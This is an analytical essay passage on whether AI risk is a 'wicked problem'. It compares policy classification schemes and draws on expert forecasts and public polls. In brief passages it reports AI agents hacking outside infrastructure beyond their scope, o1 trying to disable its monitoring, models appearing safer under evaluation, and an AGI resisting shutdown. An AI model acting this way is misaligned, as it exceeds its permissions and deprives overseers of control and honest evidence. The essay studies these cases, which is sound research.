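
In the European dispute over crops, the European Commission began with a precautionary approach, and a 2015 directive then allowed each member state to restrict or ban the growing of crops that the EU had authorised. Governments that could not agree let each other decide separately, which resembles Hisschemöller's accommodation and is not the reconciliation that IRGC hopes discussion will bring. This was possible because one country can ban a crop that its neighbour grows, whereas two countries that share a river can't decide separately about a dam.

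IRGC also arranges its classes as an "escalator", in which each step up adds people to those already taking part. Hisschemöller's procedures don't follow this pattern, because accommodation, which is meant for deep conflicts over values, involves fewer people than negotiation does. The escalator does not allow for reducing participation when a disagreement is more serious.

The advantage of the escalator is that a regulator who climbs too high still involves the scientists. Climbing too high mostly wastes time, although the delay can matter a great deal. IRGC warns against leaving people out of decisions about ambiguous risks and also against processes so inclusive that nobody reaches a decision.

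Most risks combine several characteristics, and IRGC advises regulators to classify each risk by the dominant one. In the version of the tap-water story where people agree on nothing, the source of the lead is complex, the inhibitor is uncertain, and the quarrel about landlords is ambiguous. A water company that calls complexity dominant can keep the tenants' group out of the discussion. The white paper's safeguard is to have assessors, regulators and stakeholders choose the class together in a "design discourse", which helps only if the tenants are invited.

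### Risks and problems

IRGC and Hoppe also classify different things. IRGC defines risk as the uncertainty and severity of the consequences that an activity or event has for something people value. Lead in the water is therefore a risk even if nobody has tested for it, but it becomes a policy problem in Hoppe's sense only when some group objects to it.

Complexity and uncertainty describe what people know about a risk, and a regulator can be wrong about either even when nobody objects. Ambiguity describes how people view the risk, and it is the only one of these classes that depends on disagreement. Both of Hoppe's axes also depend partly on disagreement.

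Starting from a risk also limits what people can discuss. Tenants who think their landlords are the real problem have a complaint about housing, only part of which concerns lead. IRGC tries to allow for this with a step called *pre-assessment*, in which regulators ask how different groups understand the situation before measuring anything. Its example is the American mortgage crisis that began in 2007. Critics concentrated on banks and weak regulation, but IRGC thinks an earlier and broader look would have included the political pressure to extend home ownership to poorer households, and opaque financial products.

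Regulators then carry out two studies. A *risk assessment* estimates the physical harm and its likelihood, and a *concern assessment* examines what people fear and value, and how they might react. IRGC credits this combination with helping to save the North Sea herring fishery, which had collapsed in the 1970s after regulators ignored warnings. When stocks fell again in 1995, officials studied both the fish and fishermen's concerns, included affected people in the decision, and imposed drastic quotas. The stock recovered by 2003 without a closure.

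Quotas might have saved the herring even if nobody had consulted the fishermen, so the case doesn't show how much the concern assessment contributed. Regulators and fishermen also both wanted herring in the sea and could argue about how to keep them there, while the tap-water town has no such shared goal. Pre-assessment resembles Hisschemöller and Hoppe's problem structuring, but a water authority's regulators will find it easier to record the tenants' complaint as a "concern" than to switch from lead to housing.

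Even when the two schemes seem to cover the same subject, they may be classifying different things. IRGC calls car accidents simple, while Hoppe places traffic safety among the problems with agreed ends. Both classifications can be right because they differ in scope. IRGC has in mind a particular measure, the seat belt, which everyone knows works. Hoppe is thinking of the whole field, in which officials have to guess whether a lower speed limit or a redesigned junction would save more lives.

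### Fine particles and abortion

The schemes lead to similar advice about particulate matter, the dust and soot that people breathe in from the air. Hoppe classifies it as a problem with agreed ends, which calls for negotiation and a search for better knowledge. In IRGC's terms it is plausibly an uncertain risk. Researchers know that the particles damage health, but they are less sure which kinds do the most harm or how much a particular restriction would help. Both schemes would call for scientists, factory owners, drivers and people with lung disease to discuss what to do and who should pay, but not for a public debate on whether clean air is desirable.

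IRGC adds a technique for this situation called *planned adaptive regulation*. Regulators set a rule, decide in advance when to review it, monitor its effects, and pay for research that will inform the review. IRGC says regulators have used this approach for American and European air-quality standards. It lets them act before the science is complete, and makes the first standard less final for whoever loses the argument over it. It works less well when a factory has to install expensive equipment, because the owner won't get the money back if the next review relaxes the rule.

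The schemes' agreement depends on classing the particles as uncertain. If regulators classed them as complex instead, IRGC's escalator would bring outside scientists into the discussion, but not the people who breathe the air or pay for the filters.

For abortion, the schemes differ on whether to involve the public. Hoppe classifies the Dutch debate as a problem with agreed means, for which Hisschemöller's procedure is accommodation, which involves private talks between leaders. IRGC's scheme hardly applies, because it defines a risk by uncertainty about consequences, and people who regard abortion as killing object to something they consider certain to happen. Applying it anyway would make abortion a case of normative ambiguity, and the procedure would be an open debate involving all of society.

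In the book chapter on the plural democracies of problems, Hoppe says that democracies need more deliberation to cope with ethically divisive issues. This is close to IRGC's view, so Hoppe does not side firmly with Hisschemöller here.

Ireland tried something similar in 2016 and 2017, when an assembly of 99 citizens heard evidence on abortion and recommended making it legal in much wider circumstances. In 2018 about two-thirds of voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. This is good evidence that a country can discuss abortion publicly without severe conflict. But the discussion did not reconcile the two sides, since a referendum settled the matter, and public opinion had already been moving towards legalisation. Accommodation makes more sense where the losing side might refuse to accept the result of a vote.

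### What is at stake

Two other schemes look like Hoppe's grid because they also have two axes and concern knowledge and decisions. The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz presented one in *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993). One axis, *systems uncertainty*, is how hard it is to understand and predict the subject of the decision. The other, *decision stakes*, covers the costs, benefits and value commitments that depend on the decision.

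Their diagram has three bands, which spread out from the corner where both uncertainty and stakes are low. The band nearest the corner is *applied science*, where routine methods are enough, as when a laboratory measures the lead in a sample. The middle band is *professional consultancy*, where a skilled person has to use judgement on behalf of a client, as an engineer does when choosing a treatment for an unusual water supply. The outer band is *post-normal science*, in which "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". The name alludes to the historian Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", in which researchers solve puzzles without questioning the framework they work in.

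Funtowicz and Ravetz's diagram puts a decision in the outer band if either its uncertainty or its stakes are very high. Suppose astronomers calculated that an asteroid would hit the Earth in ten years, and engineers agreed on how to deflect it. Everyone would want the same thing and accept the same facts, so Hoppe would call the problem structured. The diagram would put it in the outer band because of the stakes, although a public review of the asteroid's orbit seems unlikely to help.

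Funtowicz and Ravetz have a partial answer. They observe that an organisation with a lot to lose will challenge every step of a scientific argument against it, even when the real uncertainty is small, as tobacco companies did. High stakes can therefore create disagreement, but mainly when some people would gain from a decision that harms others, and nobody has much to gain from the asteroid.

For decisions in the outer band, Funtowicz and Ravetz recommend an *extended peer community*, in which people outside the specialism, including those affected, help check the quality of the evidence and may contribute their own. In the tap-water town, a mother might notice that the person collecting samples let the tap run for five minutes before filling the bottle, which can flush out much of the lead. A chemist who saw only the bottle couldn't know this. But the mother probably can't check the chemist's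 corrosion model, so such a community is better at showing where research doesn't match local conditions than at replacing specialist review.

This task is narrower than the learning Hisschemöller and Hoppe recommend for unstructured problems. The mother helps find out how much lead there is, and does not have to agree with anyone about what the town should do.

The stakes axis also accounts for how serious a mistake would be, which Hoppe's does not. A council could be as divided over a new park bench as over a nuclear power plant, but a mistake about the plant would be far worse, so that decision deserves much more checking. Funtowicz and Ravetz include urgency in their description of post-normal science, but neither of their axes measures it, so a town that has to choose a treatment by Friday occupies the same place in the diagram as one that can take three years.

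### Likelihoods and outcomes

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, designed a matrix that appears in *Keep it complex* (2010). One axis shows how well people know the possible outcomes, and the other shows how well they know the likelihoods. People need to know both to calculate a risk, because in the standard method, analysts multiply the harm of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. If the town's new treatment plant has a 2 per cent chance of failing, and a failure would cost $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000. A safeguard that prevents the failure is therefore worth buying if it costs $60,000.

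| | Outcomes are clear | Outcomes are unclear or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihoods are well known** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Likelihoods are poorly known** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

The calculation above is possible only in the cell called *risk*. Under *uncertainty*, the town knows what a failure would cost but not how likely it is. If the chance could be anywhere between 0.1 and 20 per cent, the expected loss lies between $5,000 and $1 million, so the town can't calculate whether the safeguard is worth $60,000. Analysts can still tell the council that the safeguard pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 1.2 per cent. The council may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above that figure than to estimate it exactly.

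Under *ambiguity*, people know the likelihoods but disagree about how to describe or compare the outcomes. Stirling's use of the word partly overlaps with IRGC's, but the matrix separates ambiguity from ignorance about likelihoods. Abortion fits better here than in IRGC's scheme because people know what the procedure does but disagree about how to describe it.

Stirling argues that no calculation is guaranteed to resolve this kind of disagreement, and cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. A simple case shows the difficulty. Three equally large groups in the town rank filters, new pipes and chemical treatment:

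- Parents prefer filters, then pipes, then treatment.
- Homeowners prefer pipes, then treatment, then filters.
- Tenants prefer treatment, then filters, then pipes.

Two of the three groups prefer filters to pipes, two prefer pipes to treatment, and two prefer treatment to filters. Whatever the council chooses, a majority prefers another option. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings always satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Many real disputes are easier. If everyone places the options along the same line, such as from shorter to longer time limits for embryo research, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting can find a winner.

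Stirling wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice, which explains how their answers change with their assumptions. *Keep it complex* supports this with a survey of 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways to produce energy. Individual studies tended to report narrow ranges, but results varied enormously across the studies, so a minister who read only one would have felt much more certain than the whole literature justified. Ezrahi similarly advises experts to report the range of scientific opinion, but Stirling would also have them explain which assumptions produce each result.

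*Ignorance* is the situation that Hoppe's grid handles worst. In 2000, Washington, D.C., switched its water disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine to reduce harmful by-products. The change dissolved a mineral crust that had been sealing the city's lead pipes, and lead levels rose sharply. Beforehand, the switch would have looked like a structured problem, because officials wanted safer water and trusted a well-known treatment. But the possible outcomes they had listed did not include a rise in lead.

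For ignorance, Stirling recommends monitoring, flexible and reversible commitments, and a variety of approaches, so that a single surprise does less damage. A council can't reserve these measures for cases where it knows it is ignorant, because it can't tell which outcomes it has failed to imagine, so it has to pay for some monitoring even when everybody agrees. Somebody also has to act on what the monitoring finds. Washington's own tests had shown high lead levels by 2002, but most residents learned about them only when a newspaper reported the results in 2004.

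## Does AI risk have the properties of a wicked problem?

Several writers have called AI risk a wicked problem, but they have different risks in mind. Some are concerned with the chatbots and digital assistants that people already use, and others with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across many fields. They also define "wicked" differently, and some of their apparent disagreements about AI are about what that word means.

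### Who calls it wicked, and why

Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, sorts AI policy problems into three tiers. AGI is alone in the top tier. The middle tier includes mass job losses from automation and the military use of AI, which Gruetzemacher considers about as difficult as climate change. The bottom tier contains merely wicked problems, such as making algorithms accountable. Gruetzemacher sets these aside because they would affect the future of humanity much less.

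Gruetzemacher checks AGI against the four features that Levin and colleagues use to define a super wicked problem. Time is running out, since most experts in one survey expected AGI within a hundred years. No international body is responsible for making it safe. People who want safe AI still buy AI products, which helps fund more powerful ones. Because the forerunners of AGI will improve people's lives, hardly anyone will want to delay them for the sake of future safety.

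A hundred-year deadline is not very urgent, and buying a product contributes little to the problem. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) has better evidence that time is short and that people trying to solve the problem also contribute to it. Dario Amodei left OpenAI over safety concerns and now runs Anthropic, which also invests heavily in AGI research. He has said that AGI could emerge in 2026.

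As with climate change, these features make AGI hard to act on but don't show that it is wicked in Rittel and Webber's original sense. Gruetzemacher also claims that cooperation on climate change benefits everybody, while cooperation on AI does not. This contrast seems too sharp, since oil exporters lose when the world cuts emissions, and nobody gains from an AI catastrophe.

In *The wicked problem of AI governance*, a paper for Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, Gurumurthy and Chami (2019) trace the problem to the world economy. They argue that the pursuit of profit shapes AI, and that AI in turn strengthens an economic order that is already unfair to poorer countries. If they are right, rules for safer models would not solve most of the problem. Someone who fears losing control of AI could reply that people in a much fairer economy might still build a system nobody can shut down, so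 the two sides are using "AI governance" to refer to different problems.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel et al., 2024) discusses assistants that make plans and carry them out for their users. It says that introducing these assistants in a way that benefits society is a wicked problem, because nobody can foresee the solution and people have to find it by trial and error. Laboratory tests can check whether one assistant is reliable, but they can't reproduce what happens when millions of assistants compete on behalf of their users.

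The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, covers wicked problems in its textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Its newsletter *The Trump Circle on AI Safety* (2024) summarises the chapter with three signs of a wicked problem: it has no single explanation or solution, attempts to solve it carry risks, and it may be unclear when the work is done. AI safety has all three signs, and so does chronic back pain, which can have many causes, risky treatments and no clear point at which it is cured.

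Doker goes further and applies all ten of Rittel and Webber's properties to AGI. Some fit well. *Alignment*, making AI systems act in line with human values, requires somebody to decide whose values count. Doker cites the Moral Machine experiment, which asked people around the world whom a driverless car should save in a crash. The preference for saving the young over the old varied greatly between regions, but people across cultures agreed on putting humans before animals. People who disagree about whom a car should hit may well also agree that no AI system should cause mass deaths. Disagreement about values therefore matters more for how an AI assistant should behave than for whether to prevent a catastrophe.

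A wicked problem has no stopping rule, which means planners can't tell when their work on it is finished. Doker applies this property to AGI itself, which might improve without limit and resist being switched off. That would be alarming, but it wouldn't show that planners lack a stopping rule. A runaway train doesn't stop by itself either, yet anyone can tell whether an attempt to stop it has worked.

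Doker also argues that AGI has no definitive formulation because experts define intelligence differently. The European Union's AI Act, however, defines "general-purpose" models by the range of tasks they can perform competently. Doker objects that this sidesteps the notion of intelligence, but a regulator doesn't have to decide whether a system is intelligent to find out whether it can break into a power station's computers.

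### Work without an end

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reaches several of Rittel and Webber's conclusions without calling anything wicked. The paper makes three claims about alignment.

Großmann first claims that alignment is not well defined, because people's values conflict and change over time, and AI may change them too. Judging a system by its results doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, exactly as its users wished. If transformers later did severe harm, anyone judging only by results would have to call that system misaligned in retrospect.

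Großmann then argues that alignment is not solvable, even when somebody has specified the target. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can check every sufficiently complex system. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day.

Finally, Großmann argues that alignment is not enough, because a system that behaves acceptably can still do harm through its effects on the world. For example, a program might send more police to areas with more recorded crime. The extra officers record more crime there, so the program sends even more.

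The claim about definitions is the weakest, because a concept with vague boundaries can still have clear cases. Großmann describes one that people can call misaligned without a theory of human values. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which AI agents hacked outside infrastructure. One agent wrote that the attack was beyond the intended scope but that it should continue, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

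The mathematical results only rule out a method that works for every system. Engineers may still be able to verify a particular system, and Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems can be solvable. Safety work still has no end, because systems and their uses keep changing. Aviation safety work never ends either, but flying has become very safe.

### The case against

Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, come closest to denying that AI risk is a wicked problem. They review ten problems chosen by AI2050, a funding programme of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and claim that realistic and precise versions of these problems are not wicked.

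They argue that separating facts from values makes progress possible. If everyone agrees on a *loss function*, a formula that scores how bad each outcome is, the factual part of a problem should have a nearly optimal solution. Engineers can also test some solutions. For example, if someone claims to have overcome a limitation of current AI, others can check whether the new system does what current systems can't.

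The condition that everyone agrees on a loss function is hard to meet because somebody has to choose the weights, as the council did when Denver was choosing a bullet for its police.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes *normative uncertainty*, where a system still has to learn what counts as good behaviour, from *normative indeterminacy*, where people have not yet settled on any standard. Under indeterminacy, somebody has to choose a precise definition of the problem, and people who wanted a different definition may feel that the engineers have solved the wrong problem.

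Leech and colleagues also concede more than their conclusion suggests, because they largely agree with the writers who call AI risk a wicked problem when discussing the problems that involve risk. Their clearest examples of problems that aren't wicked are overcoming AI's technical limits and finding valuable uses for it, which they call the field's "accelerator pedal". They consider alignment, responsible deployment, geopolitics and governance better candidates for wickedness, because nobody can say when these are solved or test the solutions. For instance, a technology that helps voters control their government is progress only for people who prefer democracy.

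The remaining difference is mostly about what "wicked" means. Leech and colleagues take it to mean unsolvable by nature, and say that rejecting the label keeps open the possibility of a solution. Gabriel and colleagues write that a wicked problem need not be intractable. Each group could accept nearly everything the other says about AI.

### Four questions in place of one

"AI risk" covers questions that have little in common, so a single verdict on all of it is unlikely to be accurate. Four examples show the range:

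- Capability: does a particular model have a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon?
- Control: could advanced AI escape human control, with catastrophic results?
- Pace: how fast should people develop AI?
- Fake nudes: what should governments do about apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images?

*Position* (2026), a paper about using AI on environmental problems, turns Rittel and Webber's properties into a diagnostic for how wicked a problem is. Gruetzemacher cautions that the properties were an aid to judgement, not a set of objective tests. The verdicts below are also judgements, and a reasonable person might shift several of them by a step.

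| Property | Capability | Control | Pace | Fake nudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. No definitive formulation** | No, once testers name a task and a pass mark | Partly: "control" and "catastrophic" have vague edges | Yes: the pace of research, release or use? | Partly: the harm is clear, but who should answer for it? |
| **2. No stopping rule** | Partly: one success settles it, but a failure doesn't | Partly: only a catastrophe would settle it | Yes: the question returns with every new model | Yes: new apps replace the old ones |
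| **3. Good or bad, not true or false** | No: the model can do it or it can't | No: the answer is true or false, even if nobody knows it | Yes: people weigh benefits and dangers differently | Yes: a law may be too weak or too broad |
| **4. No final test** | Partly: a model may do worse in tests than in use | Yes: no safe test reproduces the real situation | Yes: nobody sees what a different pace would have brought | Partly: researchers can count apps and complaints |
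| **5. No trial and error** | No: testers can try again | Yes: the worst failure allows no second attempt | Partly: a government can lift a pause but can't undo every release | No: legislators can amend a bad law |
| **6. No complete list of solutions** | No: the answer is yes or no | No: the answer is yes or no | Yes: licences, waiting periods, limits on computing and more | Yes: bans, app-store rules, blocked payments and more |
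| **7. Essentially unique** | No: the same tests work on many models | Yes: it has no close precedent | Partly: nuclear power offers some lessons | No: it resembles other abuse of intimate images |
| **8. Symptom of another problem** | No: it is a fact about one model | Partly: rivalry between developers may make it likelier | Yes: companies and states are competing | Yes: sexual harassment is older than the apps |
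| **9. Many explanations** | Partly: a failed test may be the tester's fault | Yes: bad training, hasty companies or interacting systems | Yes: profit, national rivalry or hope of medical cures | Partly: developers, app stores and users all contribute |
| **10. No right to be wrong** | Yes: a missed danger could reach millions of users | Yes: a mistaken "no" could be fatal | Yes: haste and delay can both cost lives | Yes: a weak response leaves more victims |

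The capability question clearly has only one of the ten properties, while the pace question clearly has eight and partly has the other two. The control and fake nudes questions would look equally wicked by total score, since each clearly has five properties, partly has three and lacks two. But they clearly share only the last property, which all four questions have. The fake nudes question has the properties that come with almost any public policy, such as an open-ended list of remedies, while the control question has those that concern testing, precedent and second chances.

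The wording of a question also affects its score. The questions about capability and control are factual, so they are not yet policy problems. If "Could AI escape control?" became "How should people keep AI under control?", the two "no" verdicts in that column would change to "yes", because people can propose any number of safeguards and will judge them by their drawbacks as well as their effectiveness. It may therefore be right to call the choice of safeguards a wicked problem, but that doesn't make the danger itself a matter of opinion.

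Capability tests are harder than the column of "no" verdicts suggests. A tester who gets a model to help plan an attack knows it can, but if the model doesn't help, it may lack the ability, the tester may have asked badly, or the model may behave differently under test. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models further on texts describing safety evaluations. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model with information about its tests can look safer than it is. Other researchers found that people could combine several harmless answers into a harmful one, so a tester who checks each answer separately may miss the danger.

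None of this makes the question wicked, because ordinary science has similar trouble proving that something is absent. A town that finds no lead in a hundred glasses of water hasn't shown that the next glass is free of lead, but it can test more glasses and improve its methods.

The question of how fast to develop AI fits the list of wicked-problem properties best because it combines a factual dispute with a dispute about what people should give up. Faster development might bring new medicines sooner but leave less time to find dangerous flaws. People don't know how many patients would die because of a year's delay or how much the delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe, and even if they did, they could still disagree about whether it was worth it.

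Fake nudes are less contested, because most people can see the harm in making a sexual image of a classmate without her consent. Legislators may still argue about whether a ban should cover general image editors that can do the same thing, but they can pass a narrow law, see which apps it misses and amend it. Victims can't undo what happens to them in the meantime, but the apps cause that harm, and the property about trial and error concerns harm caused by the attempted solution.

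### When there is no second attempt

Rittel and Webber's claim that planners cannot learn by trial and error is the hardest to apply, because AI companies clearly do learn this way in much of their work. They release a model, see what goes wrong and change it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Within hours it was posting racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down.

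*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* uses the chatbot Tay to show that developers need experiments, since nobody can predict everything a complex system will do outside the laboratory. It compares AI to a new drug, which doctors have to try on patients because theory can't reveal every side effect. Doker draws the opposite lesson from Tay, arguing that it was a basic chatbot, but an AGI in its place might resist being shut down, and developers would then have no chance to correct the mistake.

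Both lessons can be right, because some releases can be reversed more fully than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that regulators might need the power to order such withdrawals, much as aircraft makers have to recall faulty products.

It is much harder for a company to withdraw a model after publishing its *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy. *The Trump Circle on AI Safety* reports that Chinese military researchers built an intelligence tool from Meta's freely available Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce them. A system that has escaped control and can prevent people from stopping it would be the hardest to withdraw.

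People can still learn about large failures from small ones. In one set of tests that Doker describes, evaluators told OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal at all costs, and it tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of cases. They learned this without a disaster. It is harder to draw conclusions about more powerful systems. The textbook warns that a system may not stay safe when developers scale it up, and that deception might appear only once a system is sophisticated enough to succeed at it. If so, trials with weaker systems would reveal little about the more powerful systems that matter most.

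A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each new generation of models carries a 3 per cent chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of getting through twenty generations safely is 0.97^20, or about 54 per cent. People could easily see twenty safe generations and conclude that the danger was negligible, when it was 3 per cent each time. If each generation is more capable than the last, the record is even weaker evidence about the next one.

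The textbook advises making small systems safe and scaling them up cautiously, which it calls probably the best option but no guarantee. This approach uses trial and error while developers can still recover from mistakes, but it gives them no way to know in advance which step will be the first they can't undo.

### Does the label change what anyone should do?

A label that fits nearly every policy issue can't tell an official much about AI. One way to check is to run the same test on something mundane, such as the hour at which a town's schools open:

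When a town changes its school timetable, the problem might be tired pupils, parents' working hours or the cost of buses, so it has no definitive formulation. No timetable is final, and people judge each one as good or bad. A timetable's effects on exam results may take years to appear, and pupils can't repeat those years under a better one. The town could invent any number of timetables, and its bus routes differ from those of other towns. Tiredness has several possible explanations and may be a symptom of another problem, such as late nights on the phone. If the change goes badly, parents will blame the council.

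On a generous reading, school hours have all ten properties of a wicked problem, but the pace of AI development does not clearly have all ten. The list leaves out how much harm a mistake would do, which is the main reason people worry more about AI than about school timetables.

Doker's use of the label has the same difficulty. Doker uses it to argue that AGI differs in kind from existing AI, but also cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who argues that all new technologies pose wicked problems. If Marchant is right, existing AI poses them too, so wickedness can't be what makes AGI different in kind.

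The label also leads to conflicting advice. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that because the problem is wicked, society should learn by careful trial and error. Gruetzemacher ends by reminding readers that the planner has no right to be wrong. An official deciding whether to allow a new model could use the first argument to approve a limited release and the second to refuse it. Calling the problem wicked doesn't help the official choose between them, because the choice depends on whether anyone could reverse the release.

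Some of the practical advice is good, but it doesn't depend on calling AI risk a wicked problem. Gruetzemacher suggests a public online platform that maps the arguments about AI, and accepting adequate solutions to lesser problems to save effort for the important ones. Doker recommends combining several imperfect rules, revising them often and starting before AGI arrives. Gabriel and colleagues want continuous monitoring of how assistants affect society, including people who don't use them. Großmann recommends much the same monitoring and revision without using the "wicked problem" label.

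The idea behind the label does affect at least one decision, which is whether to stop AI development until the alignment problem is solved. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to do this. If alignment has no stopping rule, such a pause has no end date, and Großmann fears that waiting for a solution will delay other measures that people need now.

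Supporters of a pause could answer that they need only enough evidence that the next system is safe, not a final solution. They would have to say beforehand what evidence would be enough, such as independent teams trying and failing to make the system evade shutdown. People would still argue about whether those tests were adequate, but both sides would know what could end the pause.

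## Which decision procedures would the schemes assign to AI risk?

The schemes assign a procedure to each cell of the grid, so an official first has to decide which cell each of the four questions about AI (capability, control, pace and fake nudes) belongs in. Surveys give some evidence of where they belong. But most of the recent surveys of experts are about how capable AI will become, and people who agree about that may still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

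### What experts expect

Experts have given widely varying answers when asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median chance they gave of AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

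In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, was 0.38 per cent. Participants argued with each other for months and could win prizes for persuasive reasoning, but the gap hardly narrowed. These forecasts are old by the standards of the field and predate the AI systems of 2026.

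The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, company leaders and forecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, experts expect it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, while superforecasters expect it in 2047.

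Two groups can therefore nearly agree on a date while each is uncertain about it by decades. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same panel, attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Even if the experts talked until they all gave the same forecast, much of the uncertainty would probably remain.

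The forecasts can also become outdated quickly. In the 2025 paper, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous maths problems. In September 2026, Live Science reported that AI agents at OpenAI had solved the one about the equations of fluid flow.

People who build AI expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, where the survey originated. Among the adults, 39 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 per cent of the staff. A Korean summary, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the samples as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. It adds that the analysis left out adults who answered "don't know", and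 that the figure for adults rose to 44 per cent when pollsters asked again in September.

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. This matters for the grid because it suggests people agree more about today's models than about future ones.

### What the public wants

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 per cent said that AI was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. Only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly.

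*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and roughly half said so about promoting innovation. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on all three but differed more on environmental harm and on competing with other countries.

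Respondents could call everything important because nobody asked what they would give up. Asking the tap-water town whether it wants safe water has the same weakness. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 48 per cent ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, while 64 per cent feared job losses. Someone who holds both views might want AI to develop both faster and slower. Feedbagel's *Anthropic Public Record survey* reports that AI did not heavily divide Americans by party, region or education on most questions, but they may still divide over a law that requires them to give something up.

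### Testing for a dangerous ability

Whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon is the easiest question to classify. Hardly anyone wants the novice to succeed, and testers can agree on a task and a pass mark. Once they agree, the problem is structured. Thompson and Tuden would assign it to computation, and Hoppe would assign it to ruling by experts. IRGC would probably class the risk as complex, because a model may behave differently when tested, and would bring in scientists from outside the company.

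AI companies currently do much of this testing themselves. Ruling only works if the public thinks the experts are impartial, and few people think this of AI companies. LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that only 15 per cent of respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted the companies to make decisions about AI, while 43 per cent trusted independent experts. The schemes would therefore leave this question to experts but have someone outside the companies do the testing, or at least check it.

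Experts agree less about what a test result means. METR, which investigated the hacking incident described earlier, also studies how well AI can do AI research. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from several hypothetical test results. METR did this because people who accepted the same measurements still disagreed about whether automated research would transform the economy. People can therefore agree on what a model can do and still dispute the consequences. That dispute belongs in the "ends agreed" cell, and testers shouldn't present it as part of the score.

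### Keeping AI under control

Loss of control looks like a clear case of agreed ends and disputed knowledge, since few people want a catastrophe but many dispute how likely it is. However, people may not agree on what they would give up to avoid one.

Suppose a year's delay would halve the chance of extinction, but 20 million people would die because new medicines arrived later. These figures are invented, but the estimates below of the chance of extinction come from the 2022 tournament. An expert who puts that chance at 3 per cent would expect the delay to save 120 million lives on average (1.5 per cent of eight billion people). A superforecaster who puts it at 0.38 per cent would expect the delay to save about 15 million. The expert would accept the delay and the superforecaster would refuse it. Both want to save as many people as possible, so better knowledge could end their disagreement.

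Suppose two superforecasters both put the danger at 0.38 per cent. One counts only people alive today and opposes the delay, while the other also counts the generations who would never be born after an extinction and supports it. They have no factual disagreement for research to resolve.

Whether either disagreement matters also depends on how much people must give up for safety. If the delay led to only a million deaths, everyone in the example would accept it. Control therefore belongs in the "ends agreed" cell while the safeguards require little sacrifice, and moves towards the unstructured cell as they require more. Finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers requires fairly little sacrifice, but giving up a year of medical progress is a large one and is better treated as part of the dispute over pace.

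Estimates of the danger aren't purely technical either. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully companies train their models and whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. If so, two experts could agree about the technology and still give different probabilities, because one expects strict laws and the other expects none. A survey would record this disagreement about politics as one about AI. Researchers could separate the two by asking each expert for one estimate that assumes strict laws and another that assumes none.

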